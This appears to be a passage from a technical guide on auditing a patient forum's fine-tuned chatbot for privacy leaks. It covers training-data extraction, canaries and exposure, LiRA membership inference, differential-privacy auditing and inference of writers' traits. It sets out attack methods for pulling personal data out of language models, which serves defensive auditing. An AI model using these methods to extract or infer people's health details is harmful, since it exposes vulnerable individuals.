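Deduplication is therefore worth doing, but it can miss repeated text and may not reduce memorisation. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, yet one remaining document repeated some web links dozens of times, and the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared there at least 33 times. Nasr and colleagues also compared two versions of the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, and the one trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more memorised text (0.58% of its output, against 0.45%).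 The forum should test the model even if it has removed repeated text thoroughly.

Larger models generally memorise more. In a family of models that differed only in size, Makhlouf and colleagues got 6 real addresses from 5,000 prompts at 160 million parameters and 263 at 1.4 billion. The EDPB suggests that a controller's documentation may include the ratio of training data to parameters. The forum's posts come to perhaps 200 million tokens, so its model has about 40 parameters for every token, which is ample capacity to memorise them. Having fewer parameters per token wouldn't rule out memorisation. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a model much smaller than its training data, and it could still complete a social security number that they had inserted once.

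That experiment also shows why rare text is at risk. The number had nothing to do with the financial news in the rest of the data, and the model memorised it long before overfitting began. An unusual sentence about a rare illness may be easier to memorise than one of many similar complaints about tiredness.

How often personal data appears in fine-tuning text can be a poor predictor of whether a model will give it back. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent but were hardly memorised at normal training settings. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its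 usefulness for the task matter more. An auditor who tests only the most repeated personal data could therefore miss data that can be extracted.

### Recent tests on fine-tuned models

The study closest to the forum's case is Furukawa and Oprea's *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026). They took medical questions and answers from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and extended each exchange with tasks that needed personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on this data and tried to recover the details. The table shows how often the correct detail was among 50 candidates, before and after fine-tuning.

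| What the attacker has | Email address | Town | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 8% → 16% | 11% → 16% | 0% → 0.2% |
| The name and the whole conversation, minus personal details | 9% → 21% | 8% → 23% | 0% → 2.6% |

The figures before fine-tuning show how much a model can guess, since many email addresses are based on the person's name and many people live in large cities. Only the increase after fine-tuning is evidence of memorisation. The second row matters for the forum because anyone who joins can read the posts and use them as prompts.

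The increase for email addresses grew with model size. With five candidates and a summary of the person's symptoms, there was no increase at 3 billion parameters, an increase of 4.8 percentage points at 7 billion, and one of 13.8 points at 14 billion. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could reach only over the internet. Given just a name, their method found the right email address among 50 candidates for 13.2% of people, up from 5.5%.

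The researchers had placed the personal details in the answers that the model learned to write, which probably raised these rates. This kind of fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only the answers, so details in the questions affect it only indirectly. If the forum uses members' replies as the training answers, the people who wrote helpful replies are more exposed than the people who asked the questions.

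Szep and colleagues studied names that occurred only in the input and found much less. When given the exact text before a name, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the testers also supplied the name's first letter, it produced 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but both totals covered only 15 different names. For models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which is the forum's range, fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number of names they could extract.

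Fine-tuning can also expose people who never used the forum. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which access to a fine-tuning service increased leaks of personal data from the model's pre-training text.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the main dissent. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90% when their largest model produced a correct email address, compared with 50% when it failed. Many correct phone numbers followed a fax number in the prompt that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, the models recovered almost no personal data.

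This is a good reason to distrust any leak rate without a control. It doesn't refute Furukawa and Oprea, because they compare each model with itself before fine-tuning. Also, Luo and colleagues studied general models trained on web text, whereas a forum model may be trained several times on the same small collection of private posts.

### Running the test on the forum's model

The auditor can test the forum's model in five steps.

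1. **Choose the targets.** A random sample of 3,000 members allows an estimate for the whole forum. The auditor adds members with rare illnesses or much-quoted posts, but reports their results separately. For each member, the auditor marks passages that contain something personal, along with the 50 tokens before each one.
2. **Choose the queries.** These should include the true prefixes, ordinary questions that members ask, questions about a named person, and hostile prompts. Prompts that contain no training text belong in the set too. Makhlouf and colleagues got 374 real addresses from a 6-billion-parameter model with an empty email header, almost as many as the 413 they got with the opening words of real emails.
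3. **Calculate and sample.** With the weights, the auditor can calculate the probability of each marked passage directly. The passages with the highest probabilities then get thousands of attempts each, at the chatbot's normal settings.
4. **Match the output to the posts.** Software looks for exact and near matches, and a person reads the near ones. The auditor compares each output with every member's posts, because a question about one member may bring out another's illness.
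5. **Confirm each hit.** The auditor checks that the model produced the detail because of the training and not by a lucky guess, and then counts the members exposed as well as the leaks.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model that has to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, a model produced an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, and only 27 were in the Enron data. Counting every email-like string as a leak would have overstated the number of leaked addresses by about 60 times.

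Short, predictable text can match the training data by chance, so a match alone doesn't show that the model memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages it had never trained on. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably good predictions.

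They turn this comparison into a formal test. The auditor takes N control passages that resemble the target but were not in the training data, and gives every passage a score, such as its probability after the true prefix. Then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose the forum has kept some members' posts out of the fine-tuning and uses 999 passages from those posts as controls. If four controls score at least as high as the ferry worker's passage, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. Predictability alone would rarely produce such a score. But an auditor who tests 3,000 passages and treats any p up to 1% as a sign of memorisation should expect about 30 false alarms even if the model has memorised nothing. The auditor also has to check that no training post quotes the controls.

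This method also accounts for clues in the prompt. A prompt that contains the answer raises the scores of controls and targets equally, so the targets don't stand out.

If the member's details are public, a high score may not be due to the forum's fine-tuning. The original developer could have scraped her email address from her blog, for example. Running the same prompt on the model as it was before fine-tuning usually shows whether the forum's training was the source. If both versions produce the address equally readily, it probably wasn't. The address is still personal data, though, and the forum is still responsible for a chatbot that outputs it.

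Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise text that no one could realistically extract. For one large model and a set of books, passages that the model had as little as a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing scored above the controls, so they call memorised text "extractable" only if it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. This standard is too lenient for a privacy audit, since even a 5% chance of revealing someone's HIV status is a serious risk to that person. The auditor should therefore report the probability that the text will appear.

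### Canaries and exposure

Canaries avoid much of this trouble, because the auditor invents the secret and knows that it appears nowhere else. The 2018 study by Carlini and colleagues introduced the method and its score, *exposure*. To calculate exposure after the model has trained on a canary containing a random secret, the auditor ranks that secret among all possible secrets by the probability the model gives each.

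exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so its maximum exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, reached when the model ranks the true code first. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and finding the code by following the model's ranking takes 1,000 guesses instead of the million needed to try every code. A code that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1 bit, because it is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half.

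Suppose the forum adds 150 invented posts, each with a different six-digit membership code, to a copy of its training file, then fine-tunes a test model on that copy with its usual settings.

| Copies of each canary | Median exposure | Codes ranked first, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 5 bits | 0 |
| 16 | 15 bits | 8 |

With 16 copies, the typical code ranks about 30th in a million, and someone with the model's weights could find it in a few dozen guesses. The ferry worker's six copies fall between the second and third rows, which is a good reason to remove five of them.

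*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposure can reveal a slight effect even when the model never writes out the code. That makes it useful for comparing training settings. In the 2018 study, Google applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail and learned from millions of users' emails. Even a phrase that the testers had inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, far too little for their extraction method to recover it.

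A high exposure doesn't mean that the chatbot will output the secret. In one of the 2018 experiments, the inserted number ranked first out of a billion, but the model gave a different first digit the highest probability, so choosing the most likely digit at each step would not have produced the number. Canaries also measure memorisation only of text similar to them. Random codes are a reasonable substitute for phone numbers, but the auditor needs another set, such as invented combinations of town, job and illness, to test how readily the model memorises details about a person's life.

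### When the test finds nothing

Suppose the auditor tests the 3,000 randomly chosen members and extracts nothing about any of them. If a share p of all members were extractable, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The test can't rule out that the model would reveal the personal data of about 0.1% of the 50,000 members, or 50 people. The EDPB requires the likelihood of this to be insignificant for every data subject, which a clean result on a sample doesn't show.

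To have a 95% chance of including one particular exposed member, the auditor would have to enlarge the sample to 47,500 of the 50,000 members. It makes more sense to test everybody, which a controller with the weights can do. Calculating the probability the model assigns to each post takes one pass through the archive and roughly a third of the computing of one training pass. The auditor can then concentrate the repeated sampling on the members whose posts have the highest probabilities.

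The calculation also assumes that the test catches every member whose data someone could extract. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to p ÷ s. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages that Nasr and colleagues had already extracted from it. If the forum's test also caught only 3.5%, finding no hits among 3,000 members would be compatible with about 1,400 exposed people. The auditor can roughly estimate s by using the strongest available attack to find extractable canaries, then measuring what share of them the ordinary test finds.

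A test is still useful when the model gives back no personal data. If the forum accepts that its model contains such data, the result helps to show that its safeguards work.

### The model and its filters

Many chatbots filter their answers before the user sees them. The filter may block phone numbers, names, or anything that closely matches a training text. The auditor should run the same prompts on the model alone and on the complete system.

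Suppose 20,000 prompts to the bare model produce 60 leaks about 14 members. The same prompts to the complete chatbot, which includes a filter, produce three leaks about two members. The filter stops 95% of the leaks, so an ordinary user is much less likely to see one. But anyone who obtains the weights can still extract data about all 14 members, so the filter doesn't support a claim that the model itself is anonymous.

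The leaks that get past a filter deserve a close look. A filter that blocks only exact copies will miss a phone number written out in words or a member's illness described in new language. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites a paper by Ippolito and colleagues whose title includes the warning that preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy". A filter can also be too strict if it blocks every number that looks like a date or a phone number, because it may then remove a dosage or the number of a crisis line.

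For audit purposes, training a model to refuse requests for personal data is much like adding a filter. It changes the model's usual output but may leave the memorised text in place, as the gap between ChatGPT's 3.5% and its sibling model's 75% suggests. Further fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the forum should repeat the test on both the model alone and the complete system after each new round of training.

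A filter that compares the chatbot's answers with the forum's posts also creates risks. It needs a copy of the posts, or fingerprints computed from them, which the forum has to protect and to update whenever it erases a post. The filter can also confirm what is in the archive. If a user asks the chatbot to repeat a sentence and it blocks that sentence but not similar ones, the user has good reason to think that a member wrote it.

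## Testing whether a model reveals whose text it was trained on

A model that never reproduces a post can still reveal that the post was in its training data. Training usually makes a model assign slightly higher probabilities to the text it learns from. In a *membership inference* attack, someone uses this difference to judge whether a given text, or any text by a given person, was in the training data. The forum's figures in this section are invented.

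### When membership is sensitive

In one of the EDPB's examples, someone works out that Alex's data was used to make a supposedly anonymous dataset. The original data described members of a rowing club, so Alex must be a member. Few people would mind others knowing this, but the same inference about the forum's HIV section would suggest a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) included hospital discharge records in its tests, where appearing in the data is enough to show that someone has been in hospital.

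The attacker needs a text to test. If it is a post copied from the forum, the attacker already knows that the writer is a member, so the test adds little. The test reveals more if the post came from a closed section, or if the member has deleted it and the attacker wants to know whether a screenshot is genuine. The most worrying case is an employer who has a job applicant's emails and uses them to test whether the applicant's other writing was in the forum's training data.

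### Two error rates

The attack is a hypothesis test. It starts from the assumption that the forum trained the model without this person's posts. The attacker calculates a score, such as the average log-probability of the words in a text, and rejects the assumption if the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result, where "outsiders" are people with no text in the training data:

True positive rate (TPR) = people in the training data whom the attack flags ÷ all people in the training data whom it tests

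False positive rate (FPR) = outsiders whom the attack flags ÷ all outsiders whom it tests

Suppose an insurer tests writing samples from 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom are in the forum's training data. An attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10% would flag 10 of the 20 and 998 of the others, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. A second attack, with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, would flag one of the 20 and about ten of the others, so 9% of its flags would be correct. If 5,000 of the applicants were in the data, the second attack would flag 250 of them and five of the others, and 98% of its flags would be correct.

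In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They tested the simplest attack on an image classifier, which flags the images on which the model makes the smallest errors. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and unseen images. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, it was right only 48% of the time, so it couldn't confidently identify anyone's data.

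Many papers instead report the *AUC*, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like average accuracy, the AUC can hide an attack that reliably identifies a few people's texts as training data but is useless for the rest.

### Comparing the model with reference models

A high probability alone is weak evidence, because a model finds some texts easy whether or not it has seen them. "Thanks, that really helped" scores well with any model. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed, corrects for this with *reference models*:

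1. The attacker trains many models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of the available data.
2. For one text, the attacker collects the scores from the models that trained on it and, separately, from those that didn't.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group of scores.
4. The attacker calculates how likely the target model's score is under each curve, and divides the first likelihood by the second.

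Suppose the ferry worker's post about her blood disorder has an average log-probability per token of −2.10 in models that trained on it and −2.30 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The forum's real model scores −2.15, which is one standard deviation from the first average and three from the second. That score is therefore about 55 times as likely if her post was in the training data (e^(−1/2) ÷ e^(−9/2) = e⁴ ≈ 55). A thank-you post would score higher but have a ratio near 1, because both groups of models predict it equally well.

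On image models, LiRA found about ten times as many training examples at low false positive rates as earlier attacks did. The forum can run LiRA with the 20 models it needs for the A(D)/A(D′) comparison, each trained on text from a random half of its members.

### The dispute over language models

Published results on language models long contradicted each other. Some papers, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), found that attacks often barely beat guessing, while others reported AUCs of about 0.8.

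Much of the difference came from how researchers chose the unseen texts. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that used only the words of these articles, without access to any language model. By learning to tell old articles from new ones, it identified 94.7% of the training texts at an FPR of 5%, better than the best published attack on that benchmark.

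Wang and colleagues removed this flaw by taking a copy of a model saved partway through training on shuffled data and comparing texts it had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. None of the six attacks they tried on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared training texts with unseen texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The researchers tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. School mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts changed AUCs by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look effective.

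Most of these attacks used no reference models, so their failure didn't show whether stronger attacks would fail too. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The LiRA attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model was trained on each text once and had a typical amount of training data for its size. In a separate test with ten passes through the data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

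Retraining the model with the data in a different random order often changed the attack's decision about whether a single text was training data. The attack also found different texts from those that extraction finds. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. An extraction test that recovers no text therefore provides little evidence about membership.

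Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest experiment so far. They repeated a stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs, using a coin flip to choose which one. The official model, trained on the same data without the insertions, was an almost ideal reference for the attack. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

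Results varied widely around that average. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack caught about half of the posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. In a smaller test on papers, repetition raised the share caught from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. Later training the model to follow instructions reduced the average effect by only about a tenth.

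The attacks work, but they seldom give a reliable answer about a single long text that a large model was trained on only once. The forum's case is worse because its posts are short, it may train on them five times, and anyone can download the model it started from and use that as a reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested how much such a reference helps against two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The attack had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the original model as a reference, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 without it.

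The original model is a poorer reference when a lot of training comes after it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the later stage covered 50 billion tokens, and using the original model as the reference gave an AUC of only 0.603. The forum fine-tunes on about 200 million tokens, so its starting model should be a much better reference.

### Why an outsider can rarely prove it

A forum member who suspects that a company trained a model on her posts has a harder task than the forum's auditor. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she can't bound the attack's false positive rate, because she can't retrain the company's model without her posts to see how it would score them.

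Substitutes for that missing model fail in different ways. Newer posts differ in date and topic from the text being tested. Unpublished drafts fail because publishing a text affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles that use the name.

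In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers they had never inserted, because it had been trained on many similar papers. This side effect was about 1.8 times as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. So in the forum example, someone with the same rare illness who writes on another site could look like a forum member.

To solve this problem, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random string to a text before publishing it. Suppose the ferry worker adds a random six-digit number to her posts. If a company's model wasn't trained on that number, the chance that it ranks the number among the 1,000 most probable of the million possibilities is at most 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The test is valid only if the number hasn't spread to other pages that the company might have used. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden statistical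 watermarks and the extraction of long passages as sound evidence.

### Holding out members at random

The forum can make the random choice on a larger scale. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an outsider's claim about a finished model from a test the owner runs before release, for example as part of a DPIA. In the second case, the owner controls the training data.

Before training, the forum randomly picks 5,000 of its 50,000 members and removes all their posts from the training data, including passages that other members have quoted. The held-out members have, on average, the same illnesses and habits as the others, so any systematic difference in scores comes from the training.

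The auditor then scores every member and sets the threshold so that five of the 5,000 held-out members exceed it, an FPR of 0.1%. If the model revealed nothing, about 45 of the other 45,000 should exceed it too. If 1,350 do, a TPR of 3%, the model has exposed roughly 1,300 people. Because the result for any one member can vary between trained models, the auditor repeats the test on several and lists the members whom most of the models expose.

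A smaller hold-out would be a false economy. With 1,000 held-out members, one unusual person would set the threshold at an FPR of 0.1%.

These attacks need the model's output probabilities, which the chatbot can withhold from its users but anyone with the weights can calculate. During training, the forum can also track the ratio of the model's error on held-out posts to its error on training posts. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that this ratio is closely related to LiRA's success, so a rising ratio is an easily computed warning to stop training earlier.

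### Differential privacy

Every attack test leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. Differential privacy limits all possible attacks at once, including ones that nobody has invented. Let A be the training process, D the data, and D′ the same data without one person. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ

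and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. This is the leave-one-person-out comparison from the EDPB's draft, but it covers every person, every dataset and everything that anyone could calculate from the model. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the model would be equally likely to turn out any particular way with or without the person, and so would have learned nothing from anyone. A larger ε allows a larger difference.

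δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A process that published each member's posts with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise ignored them, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With 50,000 members, it would have about a 40% chance of publishing at least one person's posts.

The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. For each small random batch, ordinary training calculates how every example would change the weights and applies the average change. DP-SGD first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, so no single example can have a large effect, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps together determine the proven values of ε and δ.

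The definition also limits membership inference. If O contains all the models for which an attack would flag Anna, the probability of O is the TPR when her posts are in the data and the FPR when they aren't. So TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

### Checking ε with canaries

The proof gives an upper limit on ε, but only if the software does what the proof assumes. An audit gives a lower limit, and if that limit is above the stated ε, either the proof or the software is wrong.

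Suppose a supplier trains the forum's model and promises an ε of 1 with a δ of 10⁻⁵. The auditor writes 2,000 canaries, picks 1,000 at random to insert, and keeps the other 1,000 out. An attack flags 50 of the first group and one of the second, so the TPR is 5%, the FPR is 0.1%, and

ln((0.05 − 0.00001) ÷ 0.001) ≈ 3.9

That figure depends heavily on the single false alarm. The 95% interval for the TPR runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%, and the one for the FPR from almost zero to about 0.56%. Taking the least favourable end of each gives

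ln((0.0373 − 0.00001) ÷ 0.00556) ≈ 1.9

The data therefore support an ε of at least 1.9. That contradicts the supplier's promise of 1 but would be compatible with a promise of 2. Because of the test's size, this calculation would give a lower limit of only about 5.6 even if the attack flagged all 1,000 inserted canaries and none of the others.

The intervals assume that the 2,000 results are independent, which isn't quite true of canaries in the same model. Auditors used to avoid the problem by training hundreds of models, which is far too expensive here. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that one run is enough if the auditor decides with a separate coin flip whether to insert each canary. The auditor then guesses the results of the flips and may skip the uncertain ones. If δ is zero, each guess has at most this chance of being right:

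e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

If each canary has an even chance of being inserted into the training data, an ε of 1 with a δ of zero limits an auditor's guesses about which were inserted to 73% accuracy on average. Suppose the auditor decides beforehand to guess "inserted" for the 51 highest-scoring of 2,000 canaries, and 50 guesses are right. Under Steinke and colleagues' theorem, with the largest possible allowance for a δ of 10⁻⁵, this result implies with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 2.0.

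A low result is harder to interpret. Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image model with a proven upper limit of 4 and got a lower limit of 1.8, so the true value could have been anywhere between the two. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) acknowledges that single-run audits need less computation but can give looser limits, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) stresses that the results depend heavily on the choice of canaries. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to get more information from a single run by using the distribution of the canaries' scores instead of counting guesses. The forum should ask which canaries a supplier used before it treats a lower limit of 0.3 as reassuring.

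If the forum trains without differential privacy, it has no promised ε to check. The same calculation still summarises how much the attack revealed, which helps when comparing training settings.

### Posts, accounts and people

The formal definition concerns one person's data, but training software often protects one example at a time. For the forum, an example might be one post. Removing a member's 400 posts means removing one post 400 times, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 2 per post therefore becomes ε = 800 for that member, with a larger δ as well. Even for an average member with 40 posts, it becomes ε = 80, which is still too high to guarantee meaningful protection.

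An attacker can exploit this by adding up weak evidence from many texts. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kandpal and colleagues that studied such attacks under the name *user inference*. Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767 for one document, 0.949 for the average score of ten, and 0.990 for 20. They estimate that 13 matched pairs would usually be enough to detect training on a collection, given an almost ideal reference. One person's posts resemble each other more than those documents did, so the forum's figures might rise more slowly. But a test that examines single posts will still badly understate the risk to people who write a lot.

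*User-level* training protects each member rather than each post. The software draws a random batch of members, combines each member's posts into one change to the weights, shrinks that change to the limit, and adds noise. A member with 400 posts has no more influence than the limit allows. This lowers the model's quality more than post-level training does, because the noise has to hide one of 50,000 members instead of one of 2 million posts. The forum could also use at most 20 posts from each member, but it would lose some advice from its most experienced patients.

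*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes small-scale user-level fine-tuning on the Enron emails at ε = 1, 2 and 5. The model had 355 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned only its last layers because of memory limits. At ε = 1, choosing the public pre-training data more carefully reduced *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13%. The forum's model is more than 20 times as large, so the forum would have to test whether the method still produces a useful chatbot.

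Some privacy guarantees cover other units, such as single prompts in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026). An auditor should therefore check which unit each ε applies to before comparing two values.

Even a guarantee per member protects accounts, which don't correspond exactly to people. Someone with two accounts gets weaker protection. If six members quote the ferry worker's post, the quotations count as those members' data unless the forum removes the quotations or assigns them to her. The sister whose miscarriage a member described has no account to protect. The canaries must also match the unit the guarantee protects, so to check a guarantee per member, the auditor inserts whole invented members with 40 posts each.

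### What VaultGemma shows about cost

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, is the best-documented example of a language model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Long documents fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately, so the guarantee of ε = 2 does not hold per document, let alone per person.

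An average forum member has written about 4,000 tokens, which would fill about four such sequences if the forum kept that member's posts together. If the forum shuffled all the posts first, the member's posts could end up in 40 sequences. Sorting the training file by author could therefore reduce the worst-case ε for that member from 80 to about 10.

Researchers tested a model trained with differential privacy by prompting it with the usual 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 tokens. They found no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences. All the comparable Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

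VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. It scored 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's older training recipe. The researchers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

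*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4%. A chatbot for patients that invents more facts could harm members more than a small leak would, so the forum has to measure medical accuracy and privacy together.

The forum could partly avoid this drawback by fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy, but the guarantee would then cover only the forum's posts. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may have memorised personal data before fine-tuning.

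### Which ε could count as insignificant

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for an insignificant risk, and therefore none for ε, but a footnote in its 2026 draft gives a useful starting point. An inference counts against anonymity if it leads to a significantly different belief about someone, "on which an action could turn". Differential privacy limits exactly this change in belief. If δ is small enough to ignore,

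odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose an employer thinks an applicant is as likely as not to be in the forum's training data, so the odds are 1 to 1. With ε = 2, the odds can rise to at most e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 7.4 ÷ 8.4, or about 88%. The table shows this limit for other values of ε, and for a second employer who starts with a probability of 1%.

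| ε per member | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

If membership in the training data suggests an illness, an employer who is 88% sure that an applicant is a member could easily reject someone they would have hired at 50%. It is hard to call that change insignificant. At ε = 0.1, the change is so small that it would rarely affect a decision, but few developers could train a useful chatbot with the amount of noise this requires.

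A controller can fairly reply that these are upper limits. They allow for an attacker who knows all the other training data, and real attacks usually achieve less. With ε = 2, an employer who initially sees a 1% chance that someone is on the forum also ends at no more than 6.9%. But friends and neighbours may already be fairly sure that someone is on the forum, so the forum can't assume that everyone starts from a low probability.

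For health data, ε = 2 per member is better treated as a strong safeguard than as proof of anonymity. To claim anonymity at that level, a controller needs attack results showing that the real risk is much lower, and has to explain why a stronger attack is unlikely. If the supplier's certificate gives ε = 2 per post, the forum can't use the table until it knows how many posts each member contributed.

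## Measuring what a model can infer about a writer

A language model can infer a lot about a person from text they wrote, even if they were never in its training data. Suppose a commuter complains online about getting stuck waiting to make a "hook turn". Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, so a model that knows this can guess where the commuter lives. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such guesses, because it limits only what a model reveals about its training data. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with indirect inference of personal traits. The forum's figures in this section are again invented.

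### The Reddit experiment

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on what language models can infer about a writer. The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles and labelled eight traits wherever they found enough clues, then kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They gave the same comments to nine language models, which produced three guesses for each trait, ranked by likelihood.

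GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%.

| Trait | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 62.5% |

Labelling the profiles took two people about 112 hours in total, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

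The Reddit users never confirmed any of the labels, so these figures measure agreement with human readers. If the readers and the model both assume that someone who writes about engineering is a man, that guess counts as correct. The readers had extra help, though, including the names of the forums and, for hard cases, a search engine. A second reader labelled about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of. The researchers took comments only from forums likely to reveal personal traits, so comments from an average account would probably reveal less.

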